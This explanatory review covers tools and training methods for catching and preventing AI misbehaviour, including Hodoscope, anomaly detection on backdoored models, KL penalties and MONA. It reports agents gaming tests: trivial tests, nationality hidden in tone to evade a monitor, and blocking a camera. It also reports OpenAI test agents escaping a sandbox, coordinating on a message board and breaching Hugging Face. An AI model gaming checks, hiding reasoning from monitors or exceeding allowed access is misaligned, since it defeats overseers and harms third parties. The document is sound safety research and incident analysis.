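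All these counts cover only the group that contains the misbehaviour. Someone with runs from 15 models and no suspicions would have to check the top of 15 lists, which at four actions each is still only 60 actions. They would also have to recognise the misbehaviour themselves, whereas in these tests a rule identified it.

### A judge that saw nothing wrong

Many developers already use language models as judges to look for misbehaviour. Zhong and colleagues gave one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, an action from the SWE-bench runs in which the agent had read the version history to find the correct fix, and asked whether anything about it was suspicious. The judge called it "a routine investigation step". After they described the known exploit, the same judge recognised the problem.

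This is a single example, and programmers do read version history for good reasons. A person who saw only that action might well have given the same answer as the judge. The behaviour stood out on the map because one model did it much more than the others, a comparison the judge did not have.

Judges have other weaknesses. In *Hodoscope Visualization for Efficient Human Supervision* (2026), a post announcing the tool, Zhong and colleagues write that judges were surprisingly easy to persuade when an agent gave a sophisticated justification for cheating. They suggest this may be because agents and judges have similar training. Deshpande and colleagues found that judges often passed a hack if the user in the conversation had accepted the result.

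If a judge has to know what to look for, giving it Hodoscope's discoveries might improve it. Zhong and colleagues tested this on ImpossibleBench by adding six examples of cheating, with comments, to the instructions of four judges. The judges already had instructions to look for cheating and to treat any change to the tests as unacceptable. The table gives each judge's AUROC and the share of cheating runs it caught at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of honest runs.

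| Judge | AUROC without examples | AUROC with examples | Caught without examples | Caught with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.619 | 0.684 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 | 0.712 | 36% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.905 | 0.907 | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 0.967 | 0.926 | 86% | 58% |

The examples helped the two weaker judges but made the strongest one much worse. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the strongest judge could already recognise these patterns, and that the examples drew its attention away from other kinds of cheating. They tried only one set of six examples, so a different set might have done less harm. Still, anyone who turns past surprises into instructions for a judge should check that the judge hasn't become worse at spotting other kinds of cheating.

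### Where the comparison fails

Hodoscope needs at least two groups, and someone has to choose them sensibly. With only one group, it looks for dense clusters instead, as in the second row of the table of reading orders.

The comparison also loses its advantage when every group misbehaves to the same extent. If the three models in the earlier example all had a density of 0.30 at the same point, the difference would be zero for each, however bad the behaviour was. On Commit0, several models may have copied from the version history, and MiniMax-M2.5 stood out because it copied much more. If all 15 models had copied equally often, the comparison would not have singled out any of them.

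Another problem is that a strategy that appears in a single run may not form a visible cluster, and the ranking gives little weight to isolated points. This could matter a great deal if the strategy is seriously harmful.

Finally, the map shows that a behaviour is distinctive but not whether it is wrong. A model may just have an unusual way of finding bugs. Zhong and colleagues deliberately left that judgement to a person, since what counts as misbehaviour can depend on where a system is used.

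A proof in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) suggests that some outside judgement is unavoidable. It concerns a form of reinforcement learning in which a program, the verifier, marks a model's answers. The proof compares a world where every answer the verifier accepts is correct with one where some accepted answers are wrong and the model is exploiting the verifier's mistakes. The verifier gives the same marks in both worlds, so training leaves the same record of prompts, answers, rewards and updates. A monitor that applies a fixed rule to this record must therefore give the same result in both worlds, and that result will be wrong in one of them.

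Monitors can still be useful in practice, because designers usually know something about which answers are correct. But they have to get that knowledge from outside the training record, for example from a trusted policy or a person who reads the answers.

### Tools that start with a question

Other tools for examining runs usually start with a question the user has. For example, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had evaluated too many models on too many benchmarks for people to read every transcript, so it used language models to search for cheating. It built its system on Inspect, an evaluation platform from the UK's AI Security Institute.

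The institute has since developed its own tool for this purpose, Inspect Scout, with Meridian Labs. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* recommends seven steps. The user states a purpose, organises the transcripts, reads a few of them, and narrows the question down to a concrete signal. They then design a "scanner" to detect it, check the scanner against human judgements, and use the results. Existing scanners detect refusals, signs that a model knows it is being tested, and attempts to use unavailable tools. A sample scanner from UK AISI gives a yes-or-no answer on whether a faulty environment stopped the agent from completing its task.

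Users can ask broader questions with Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce. *Docent Agent* describes how a user might ask why one version of a model does worse than another. An AI agent then compares failed and successful runs, groups the failures, and writes a report that cites the runs behind each claim. In a narrower example from Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, a language model checks each transcript for attempts to open files that don't exist, and a later step groups the results by cause.

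Zhong and colleagues say that Inspect Scout and Docent require the investigator to have a behaviour in mind, and that Hodoscope belongs at an earlier stage. This description fits Inspect Scout's scanners, although its pipeline includes reading some transcripts before choosing a signal. It fits Docent less well. Transluce presents Docent as a way to "surface new behaviors", and users can ask for an agent's main failures without specifying what they might be. Transluce also mentions users who monitor training runs for unexpected behaviour.

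The two approaches differ more in how they choose what a person sees. Docent relies on what a language model rates as important, while Hodoscope relies on how much more often one group does something than the others do. An agent that passes a test by cheating hasn't failed it, so a search for failures could easily miss the cheating, as could a language model that classes the behaviour as routine. But a tool that starts with a question can find a behaviour that every model shares, if someone thinks to ask about it. It can also measure how common the behaviour is, which Hodoscope's map is not designed to do.

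### Looking for anomalies inside a model

Comparing outputs can't reveal an odd mechanism that produces ordinary outputs, as in Thompson's circuit. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to identify when a model has reached its output through unusual internal processing, even if the output is correct. It requires some examples in which the model is known to work normally, but nobody has to understand the processing.

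Researchers mostly test these methods on models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that is deliberately trained in and appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. They use backdoors because they can't reliably produce models that develop deceptive reasoning naturally. Most general methods record the network's internal activity on normal inputs and check whether its activity on a new input looks different. Earlier research showed that training the model to keep its activity looking normal could defeat these methods.

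Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid looking at the activity. They make many slightly altered versions of the model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that training sets. They then measure how the model's error on the new input changes from version to version, and how its error on each trusted example changes. If the new input relies on the same machinery as the trusted examples, the errors should rise and fall together:

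score(x) = average, over trusted examples z, of the correlation between the error on z and the error on x

Nobody knows the right answer to a new input, so the error on x measures how far the output departs from the unaltered model's own answer. A low score means the trusted examples don't account for what the model is doing.

When the trigger was a fixed phrase and training was complete, the method achieved an AUROC of 1.000 on a language model with two billion parameters, but the best older method was nearly as good at 0.972. The gap was wider when the model had to infer from a short biography that the user was a software engineer, with the new method scoring 0.982 and the best older one 0.761. On a model trained to disguise its activity, the scores were 1.000 and 0.910.

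These results may not carry over to strategies that a model learns by itself. A backdoor is a separate mechanism that ordinary inputs never activate. A model that has learned to get high scores from a faulty scorer might use much the same mechanisms for honest and dishonest answers, which would make them harder to separate. The method is also slower than the older ones, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using a faster detector first and theirs to confirm its alarms. The method also needs examples in which people trust the model's processing as well as its answers, and these may be hard to obtain for a model that nobody fully understands.

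Researchers can also compare two models' internal activity. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained a network to describe this activity in terms of features, which are patterns that often correspond to a recognisable idea, and reserved some features for each model alone. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, they found a feature they had not known about that controls refusals on copyright grounds. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich because of copyright concerns.

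Most of the features that the method assigned to only one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. Some of the meaningful ones did not reappear when Jiralerspong and Bricken repeated the training. They therefore recommend the method for preliminary screening, followed by tests of whether each promising feature affects what the model does.

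## Training systems to stay within what overseers foresee

Hodoscope and similar tools search for odd behaviour after a system has produced it. Designers can also try to prevent such behaviour by training the system to do only what its overseers would expect. An overseer is whoever judges the system's behaviour during training or use, and is often the designer. If this training succeeds, both unpleasant and pleasant surprises become rarer.

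### The KL penalty

The usual method builds the comparison with a reference into the training objective. Instead of maximising the average reward alone, training maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy being trained, π_ref is a fixed reference policy, and β sets the penalty per unit of divergence between them. For a chatbot, the reference is usually the same language model before reinforcement learning, when it had only learned to predict text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) write in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that developers trained all the leading language models of the time to stay close to such a reference.

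The divergence has an exact meaning in terms of surprise. Averaged over what π does,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Shannon surprise of someone who expects π_ref − Shannon surprise of someone who knows π

If a policy's divergence from the reference is 3 bits, its behavior surprises an observer who expected the reference by 3 bits more than one who knew exactly what to expect. If designers know the reference well, a small divergence should mean that little of the new policy's behavior will seem strange to them.

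Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reference policy for CoastRunners races the boat properly in 1,023 of 1,024 runs and circles in the lagoon in the other. Racing scores 1.0 and circling scores 1.2. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each strategy's reference probability by 2 to the power of reward/β, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Circling scores 0.2 more, so its odds grow by a factor of 2 to the power of 0.2/β.

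| β (cost per bit) | Growth in the odds of circling | Share of runs spent circling | Divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Unlimited | 100% | 10 bits |
| 0.01 | 2²⁰, about a million | 99.9% | 10 bits |
| 0.02 | 2¹⁰, about a thousand | 50% | 4 bits |
| 0.05 | 2⁴ = 16 | 1.5% | 0.04 bits |

With β at 0.05, the penalty keeps the boat racing, but at 0.01 it hardly helps. A designer who could recognise circling would raise β until it stopped, but one who did not know the lagoon existed would have to guess the value. If the reference policy never circled, any policy that sometimes did would have an infinite divergence from it, and no positive β would allow circling. The penalty, however, treats good and bad departures from the reference alike, as the distances in Polynomaly do, so an excellent racing line with the same score as circling, and the same rarity under the reference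 policy, would be just as hard to learn.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the best policy's gain in reward always equals β times the sum of its divergence from the reference and the reference's divergence from it. In the third row, the boat gains 0.02 × (4.00 + 0.99), or about 0.10, by circling half the time. So at a given strength of penalty, more reward always comes with more departure from the reference.

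*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) provides some evidence that the penalty works. Policies trained on an ordinary reward model (a network that predicts how people would rate an answer) did much better with the penalty. Without it, they moved far from the reference and performed badly. In the same study, the penalty was unnecessary with a "pessimistic" reward model, which avoids overrating unfamiliar answers.

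How well a penalty for diverging from a reference policy works depends on the kind of error in the reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that if very large errors are rare enough, weakening the penalty lets the best policy become arbitrarily useful. If the errors are "heavy-tailed", so that huge ones are less rare, a policy can earn unlimited reward while being no more useful than the reference. Suppose the reference gives an answer once in a million times and the reward overrates that answer by a million points. A policy that gives it once in a thousand times raises its average reward by about 1,000 while diverging from the reference by less than 0.01 bits. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured seemed to have the safer kind of error, but the researchers warned that future sources of reward might not.

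### When the reference only imitates people

Designers want to keep a system close to a policy they trust, such as the behaviour of careful people. But they only have a model that imitates people, and Cohen and colleagues showed that keeping a system close to that model does not keep it close to how people behave.

Suppose human players would never circle in the lagoon, but a model that imitates them can't be certain of this and gives circling a probability of 1 in 1,024. The model is still an excellent imitation, since the divergence of the humans from it is only 0.0014 bits. A policy that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the humans, because it sometimes circles in the lagoon, which they would never do.

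An imitator should give some probability to such behaviour, because it has no examples of what people do in unfamiliar situations and would be overconfident to rule much out. A good predictor also gives more probability to simple possibilities than to complicated ones. Reinforcement learning can then make a simple, unlikely behaviour common if it earns a high reward.

The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator, which Cohen and colleagues call ξ. It considers every computer program that might be generating the human's actions and gives each program an initial weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. It then updates the weights by Bayes' theorem as it watches. No real computer could carry this out in full. The theorem states that there is a constant d such that, for any utility function U (the quantity the agent maximises) and any event E that happens for the first time, the following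 holds. For any target v below the highest expected utility the agent could achieve, some policy π exceeds v, and, measured in bits,

KL(π ‖ ξ) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ(h))

K is the length of the shortest program that computes something or, for an event, recognises it. The last term concerns the target multiplied by the probability that ξ gave to the history h up to that point, and one can often choose v to make this product simple. The bound means that once something simple and unprecedented has happened, an agent can pursue its objective almost as well as possible while staying within a modest distance of the imitator. The bound does not depend on how well the humans behaved.

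The proof is short enough to outline:

1. Take any program that might describe the humans. Write a second program that behaves identically until E happens and then pursues U.
2. The second program is longer only by the code for recognising E, computing U and searching for a policy. Call this extra length Δ bits. Its initial weight is then at least 2 to the power of −Δ times the weight of the original.
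3. Until E happens, the two programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data about the humans can favour one over the other.
4. When E happens, the imitator therefore still gives a probability of at least 2 to the power of −Δ to the pursuit of U. A policy that switches to it for good pays at most Δ bits.

If Δ were 20 bits, the imitator would assign the switch a probability of about one in a million. A policy that was certain to switch would use 20 bits only once, however long it acted afterwards. The agent could also imitate people faithfully until E happened and save its allowance for that moment.

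More training data helps surprisingly little. It makes some events familiar, so the agent has to wait for a more complicated one, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. They note that self-driving car developers have enormous datasets and still meet unprecedented road conditions all the time.

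The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but ordinary training might not find it. The theorem also gives no value for Δ. Code for a search procedure and Bayes' theorem would probably take at least hundreds of bits, so a limit of 20 bits over an agent's whole life might well exclude the policy. But a developer who thinks about the limit per token could easily allow far more. A hundredth of a bit per token sounds strict, but it adds up to 10,000 bits over a million tokens.

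A different measure of distance doesn't solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues considered limiting total variation distance, which caps how much probability a policy can move from some behaviours to others. With a limit of 0.1, the boat could circle in 10% of its runs even if the reference perfectly copied people who never circle. They conclude that KL divergence is the better choice and that the reference needs to change instead.

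### A teacher that says nothing

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an open language model trained only to predict text, played the student and served as the reference for the teacher. Another model scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

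They first tried an ordinary penalty but could not find a suitable strength. Once the agent had found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty made no difference, and when they made the penalty strong enough to prevent that, the agent never learned anything. They therefore gave the agent a fixed budget of divergence for the whole conversation, either 10 or 20 nats. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.)

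The agent with 20 nats learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. The scoring model rated an empty reply as neutral, which gave a reward of 0.5. Empty turns take up very few tokens, so the agent could collect this reward repeatedly. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. It used most of its nats at the start, because a text predictor assigns a higher probability to empty turns once a conversation contains several. The agent with 10 nats had too few to become completely silent, but it used nearly all of them moving towards silence.

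GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of conversations and preferred the untrained reference to the 10-nat teacher 84.7% of the time and to the 20-nat teacher 88.7% of the time. It also preferred the 10-nat teacher to the 20-nat teacher 82.3% of the time, so the agents that could move further from the reference behaved worse.

A budget of 10 nats corresponds roughly to behaviour that the reference would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student making remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent stayed close to the imitator but moved much further from the people the imitator imitates. They did not measure this in the training data, but their judgement seems reasonable.

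They also doubled the length of the conversation without changing the total divergence budget. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the agent now had half as much divergence per token. The agent used divergence on the switch only once and then had longer to benefit from it. They therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence over a conversation instead of the divergence per token.

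The experiment doesn't test the whole theory, because Mixtral is not an ideal predictor and the agent did not wait for an unprecedented event or plan very far ahead. But it shows that a budget that looks tight can allow a complete change of strategy if the new strategy is simple.

### An imitator that asks for help

The remedy that Cohen and colleagues propose is a more cautious reference. It keeps a set of all the reasonably plausible models of the humans and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose three models remain plausible for the teacher's next move:

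| | Answers | Asks a question | Says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Model 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |

The lowest probabilities add up to only 0.90. With the remaining probability of 0.10, the imitator takes no action and asks a human what to do. (The numbers are invented.)

If the correct model of the humans is in the set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the humans do. A policy therefore diverges from the imitator at least as much as it diverges from the humans, so limiting its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the humans. The imitator gives zero probability to anything the humans would never do, so a policy within the limit can't do it. Cohen and colleagues summarise the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with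 "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

The guarantee requires someone to be available to help, and the agent is most likely to ask in unfamiliar situations, where help may be hard to give. An earlier proof shows that the cubes of the request probabilities have a finite sum, so requests do become rare, but this may happen slowly. If the probability at step t were 1/√t, for instance, the sum would be finite, but the agent would still make about 2,000 requests in its first million steps.

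The plausible models might also disagree so much that the imitator assigns almost no probability to anything. Nobody knows how to compute the imitator's probabilities for a real language model, or even approximate them well, so there are no experiments to report. One could train several models and use the lowest probability among them, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might be wrong in the same cases.

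Finally, an agent that stays close to human behaviour cannot do everything a more capable system could. Cohen and colleagues say they have no way to achieve "A+ performance", only performance that is decently superhuman and not catastrophic.

### Approving one step at a time

A second proposal does not rely on distance. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out that a policy's KL divergence from a reference is not directly connected to how dangerous, hard to supervise or surprising the policy is. This is consistent with the exact formula above, which describes an observer who predicts every token. Rewording every sentence of an answer could add many bits of divergence without surprising a designer, while changing "refuse" to "accept" might add very few.

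Researchers at Google DeepMind wanted to prevent reward hacks that overseers would fail to notice. They focused on multi-step hacks, in which an agent needs at least two actions to earn the undeserved reward. For example, an agent might interfere with a sensor and later exploit the false reading. Their method is called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA).

In state sᵢ, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action aᵢ that maximises

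r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

where r is the reward, E is an average over what may happen next, and γ is a number up to 1 that discounts later rewards. MONA favours the action that maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + A(sᵢ, aᵢ)

The approval A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the action's results. The agent can still learn to take useful early steps in a long plan, but only if the overseer can understand why they are useful.

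For example, suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Thorough tests and trivial tests both earn 0.1 at the first step, but the agent later earns 0.6 with thorough tests and 1.0 with trivial ones. Ordinary training compares the totals, 0.7 and 1.1, so it teaches the agent to write trivial tests. MONA compares only the first-step rewards, which are equal, so the agent gains nothing by making its later work easier, even if nobody has noticed that trivial tests are a problem.

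Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this. When choosing an action, an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, whereas a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the immediate state, reward and approval. The MONA agent therefore still has a reason to mislead the overseer about the current step.

### Three test environments

Farquhar and colleagues gave ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA the same rewards, including the same approval, in each of their main experiments. The methods differed only in whether later rewards affected the training of earlier steps.

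In the test-driven development experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, read a programming problem, wrote ten tests and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but not for whether they covered the problem. The experiment used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, with ten training runs for each method. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training.

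After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing one trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. The ordinary agent earned more measured reward than the MONA agent but did worse on a separate set of good tests. A careful reader might have noticed the difference earlier, because the ordinary agent's tests were already narrower after 300 to 400 steps. On a problem about capitalising words in a sentence, for instance, it never tested an input with more than one word.

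In the loan application task, the same model summarised a fictional application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to grant the loan from that summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

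The ordinary agent's score exceeded 0.4, while the MONA agent's stayed near 0.4. A monitor that looked for references to nationality found almost none, and its average penalty was below 0.002 on a scale up to 1. The ordinary agent had hidden the information in its tone, describing the same finances more negatively if the applicant was English than if they were Welsh. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, but the MONA agent's did not. They ran each method five times.

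The researchers suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before the experiment began, so the monitor may not have taught the agent to hide its reasoning. In one run, they accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information.

In the Camera Dropbox environment, an agent on a 4 × 4 grid earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. The designers want it to deliver one box. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. The researchers varied how many steps ahead the training looked. The agent delivered a single box when training looked one step ahead, as MONA does, but learned to block the camera when training looked far enough ahead.

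The researchers also trained neural networks on this task. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) analysed the data they released and found that the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of games and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Even when training began with an agent that always cheated, MONA stopped it from cheating.

The camera results are impressive, but the approval came from a program that already knew how to do the task properly. When the researchers added random errors to that program, the agent had to look further ahead to succeed, but it could still do so without cheating over a range of look-ahead lengths. That range was wider when blocking the camera took more boxes. Outside an experiment, nobody knows how many steps the shortest hack would take.

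### What MONA leaves open

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step. An agent in the programming environment could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, and a chatbot could flatter its user in a single reply. Farquhar and colleagues argue that these hacks are usually easier to detect, provided designers make each step small enough to judge.

MONA only stops the later reward from encouraging the earlier steps of a multi-step hack, so it does not guarantee that an agent will avoid such hacks. The first step might happen to look good to the overseer, or the agent might have acquired a goal of its own in earlier training.

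### The price of foreseeability

MONA is designed to exclude plans that would work but whose value overseers can't see. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's move 37 would have been difficult or impossible to learn this way, because the foresight behind it surprised people. They expect that MONA agents will, almost by definition, earn less measured reward than ordinary agents.

Restricting a system to strategies its overseers can foresee would be pure loss in Go. Where the reward may be faulty, though, a strategy they don't understand could be either a discovery or an exploit, and they may have no way to tell which. Suppose 90% of such strategies are good and gain 1 each, while 10% are bad and lose 20 each. Allowing them all loses an average of 1.1 per strategy, so it is better to do without them. If the bad ones lose less than 9 each, it is better to allow them all. Nobody has good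 estimates for real systems of how often such strategies are bad or how much harm the bad ones do, and the harm probably depends a great deal on what the system controls.

In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to improve monitoring first rather than use MONA on the systems of the day, whose hacks people could usually find and fix before they did serious harm. They proposed MONA for systems whose hacks people will be unable to detect, and for cases where even a few hidden failures would be intolerable. They also warned against using a weak monitor as a training signal, comparing it to using weak antibiotics, which select for resistant bacteria.

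The loss in performance need not be large. If the approval reflects how well a human expert would do from each point onwards, an ideal MONA agent does at least as well as that expert. If the approval is perfect, the agent does as well as any other. In the programming experiment, the MONA agent earned less measured reward but wrote better programs, so designers who judged by that reward would have chosen the worse agent.

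### Better-informed approval

Overseers might reduce the problem of lost plans by learning to foresee more. They could spend weeks studying an action during training, or ask the agent to explain it. Grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas got better at finding its moves, so people can learn to foresee more than they do now. However, an explanation also gives the agent another way to mislead the overseer within a single step.

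Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways of forming an approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer judges an action | What this rules out or lets through |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help the overseer finish the task | Rules out plans the overseer could not carry out |
| Predicts how useful it will be if the agent continues | Rules out plans whose value the overseer cannot see |
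| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market | Lets through hacks that the predictor foresees but does not report |
| Finishes the task from that point and looks at the result | Lets through hacks that the agent can nudge the overseer into completing |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator and looks at the result | Lets through most hacks, except those that rely on something the simulator lacks |
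| Lets the agent finish in reality and looks at the result | Gives the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second method to be right in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments. They illustrate the danger of the third method with the loan task. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality in a summary and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without learning that it was a hack. A better forecast therefore helps only if the overseer also understands why the plan works.

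The MONA paper tested something close to the fourth method by having a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and using the result as the approval. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone influenced that copy, and nationality again affected the decisions. MONA therefore depends on the overseer judging whether a plan looks good, not whether it worked. This rule is strange because people normally improve their judgement by checking results.

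Heath began to explore the range of methods by replacing the perfect approval in Camera Dropbox with approval that a simple program learned from examples. The best of these agents never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of games. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and most settings had only one run. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring back the cheating.

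The program that supplied the approval scored each action by its estimated probability of leading to intended behaviour, minus its estimated probability of leading to cheating. Training it required examples in which the cheating was already labelled. An overseer who has such examples has already found the hack, whereas MONA is meant for hacks that nobody has found. A better test would take approval from people who had never heard of blocking the camera, or from a model standing in for such people.

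## Warnings noticed but not acted on

In 2026, OpenAI staff saw signs of an unintended strategy several times over about six weeks, but the tests that produced it continued until agents had broken into another company.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. One of its tests, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the results would show everything the models could do. Some agents broke out of the sandbox and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The research model did most of the damage. Most of the dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26,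 2026.

### From the first messages to the restart

On May 12, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach. It left a note on a shared internal service, asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the service gradually became a message board.

Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the message board. The team also saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. OpenAI has not said which team this was, how its members interpreted what they saw, or whom they told. In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the message board.

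On June 27, a security monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity on the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using a shared service to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents had gained administrator access to the service the day before, but responders discovered this only in July.

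Late on July 4, the agents overloaded the service, and it stopped working. An alert followed on July 5, and this time responders found that someone had taken over the service with administrator rights. They took it offline the same day. Over July 5 and 6, OpenAI removed the credentials the agents had shared, blocked the route they had used and rebuilt the service. It also reported the flaw to the software's maker. But the leaders in charge of OpenAI's response did not know that agents had been exchanging messages, or why that mattered.

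Rebuilding the service happened to erase the message board. Security tests resumed on July 7, and by the end of July 8 agents had reached the internet again and set up a new board.

### The breach and its discovery

Between July 11 and 13, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories without anyone at OpenAI knowing. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. The software developer Simon Willison notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already described the attackers as autonomous AI agents.

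On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Anyone who knew that OpenAI's own agents had been taking a hacking test and had repeatedly reached the internet might have asked whether those agents were responsible. The people who contacted Hugging Face either did not know about the agents' activity or did not connect it to the break-in.

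Just after noon UTC on July 19, OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert, for unusual use of credentials on OpenAI's own network. The activity that triggered it was separate from the Hugging Face breach. The alert would not have occurred if the agents had stopped on July 13. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, that OpenAI kept in cloud storage.

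On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with a third company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. The two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident, and OpenAI told the public on July 21. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had not known about the breach until a week after it happened.

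### Why nobody stopped the tests

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* said the company "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs, but missing a warning is different from failing to act on it. Responders noticed the June alert, investigated it, and correctly described much of what the agents were doing.

Their reasons for letting the run continue anyway are partly guesswork. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. But the report suggests several explanations.

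One possible reason the warnings were not acted on is that odd behaviour is normal in a security test. An agent probing an office network would be alarming, but ExploitGym's tasks require agents to attack software. By the earlier base-rate arithmetic, an alert that honest work sets off as often as misbehaviour does is almost worthless as evidence. Tracing the June activity to ExploitGym may have reassured the responders, because it seemed to explain why agents were behaving like hackers.

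The message board was much better evidence of an unintended strategy than the network activity was, because agents working on separate ExploitGym tasks had no reason to communicate. The messages may still have looked less strange than they should have, because OpenAI trains its models to work in teams in some settings, using a tool provided for the purpose. OpenAI also acknowledges that designers sometimes want an agent to find a hidden shortcut, which makes it hard to say where cheating begins.

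Another explanation is that the people who saw the behaviour did not decide what to do about it. The team in May and the responders in June knew about the message board, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not. They therefore had to judge the takeover of the service without the two earlier observations that would have explained it.

They treated it as an ordinary security problem and closed the hole, which is a reasonable response to an intruder who has found one way in. But the agents were still under pressure to pass the same tasks, so closing one route gave them a reason to look for another. A specialist in how training shapes behaviour might have expected this. OpenAI now says that such behaviour doesn't always fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents, and that recognising it can take several kinds of specialist.

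OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated January 12, already expected managers to "promptly escalate issues", so the problem was probably not the lack of a written duty to pass on concerns. Such a policy is easy to follow when someone is sure they have an issue, but it doesn't help a team decide whether an odd message between two agents counts as one.

Commercial pressure may also have mattered. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces the opening of a New York Times report about two employees who emailed executives because they were worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to the newspaper, executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time. The emails were about monitoring in general, so they don't show that executives knew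 about the message board. But staff who believed that tests had to stay on schedule would have needed a stronger reason to stop one.

### Tasks that nobody had solved

OpenAI also did not know which ExploitGym tasks were possible, though the test's creators had suggested that some might not be. When OpenAI checked after the incident, it found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). Some of these may just be very hard, but agents that concluded they could not solve a task properly had a strong reason to look for another way to pass.

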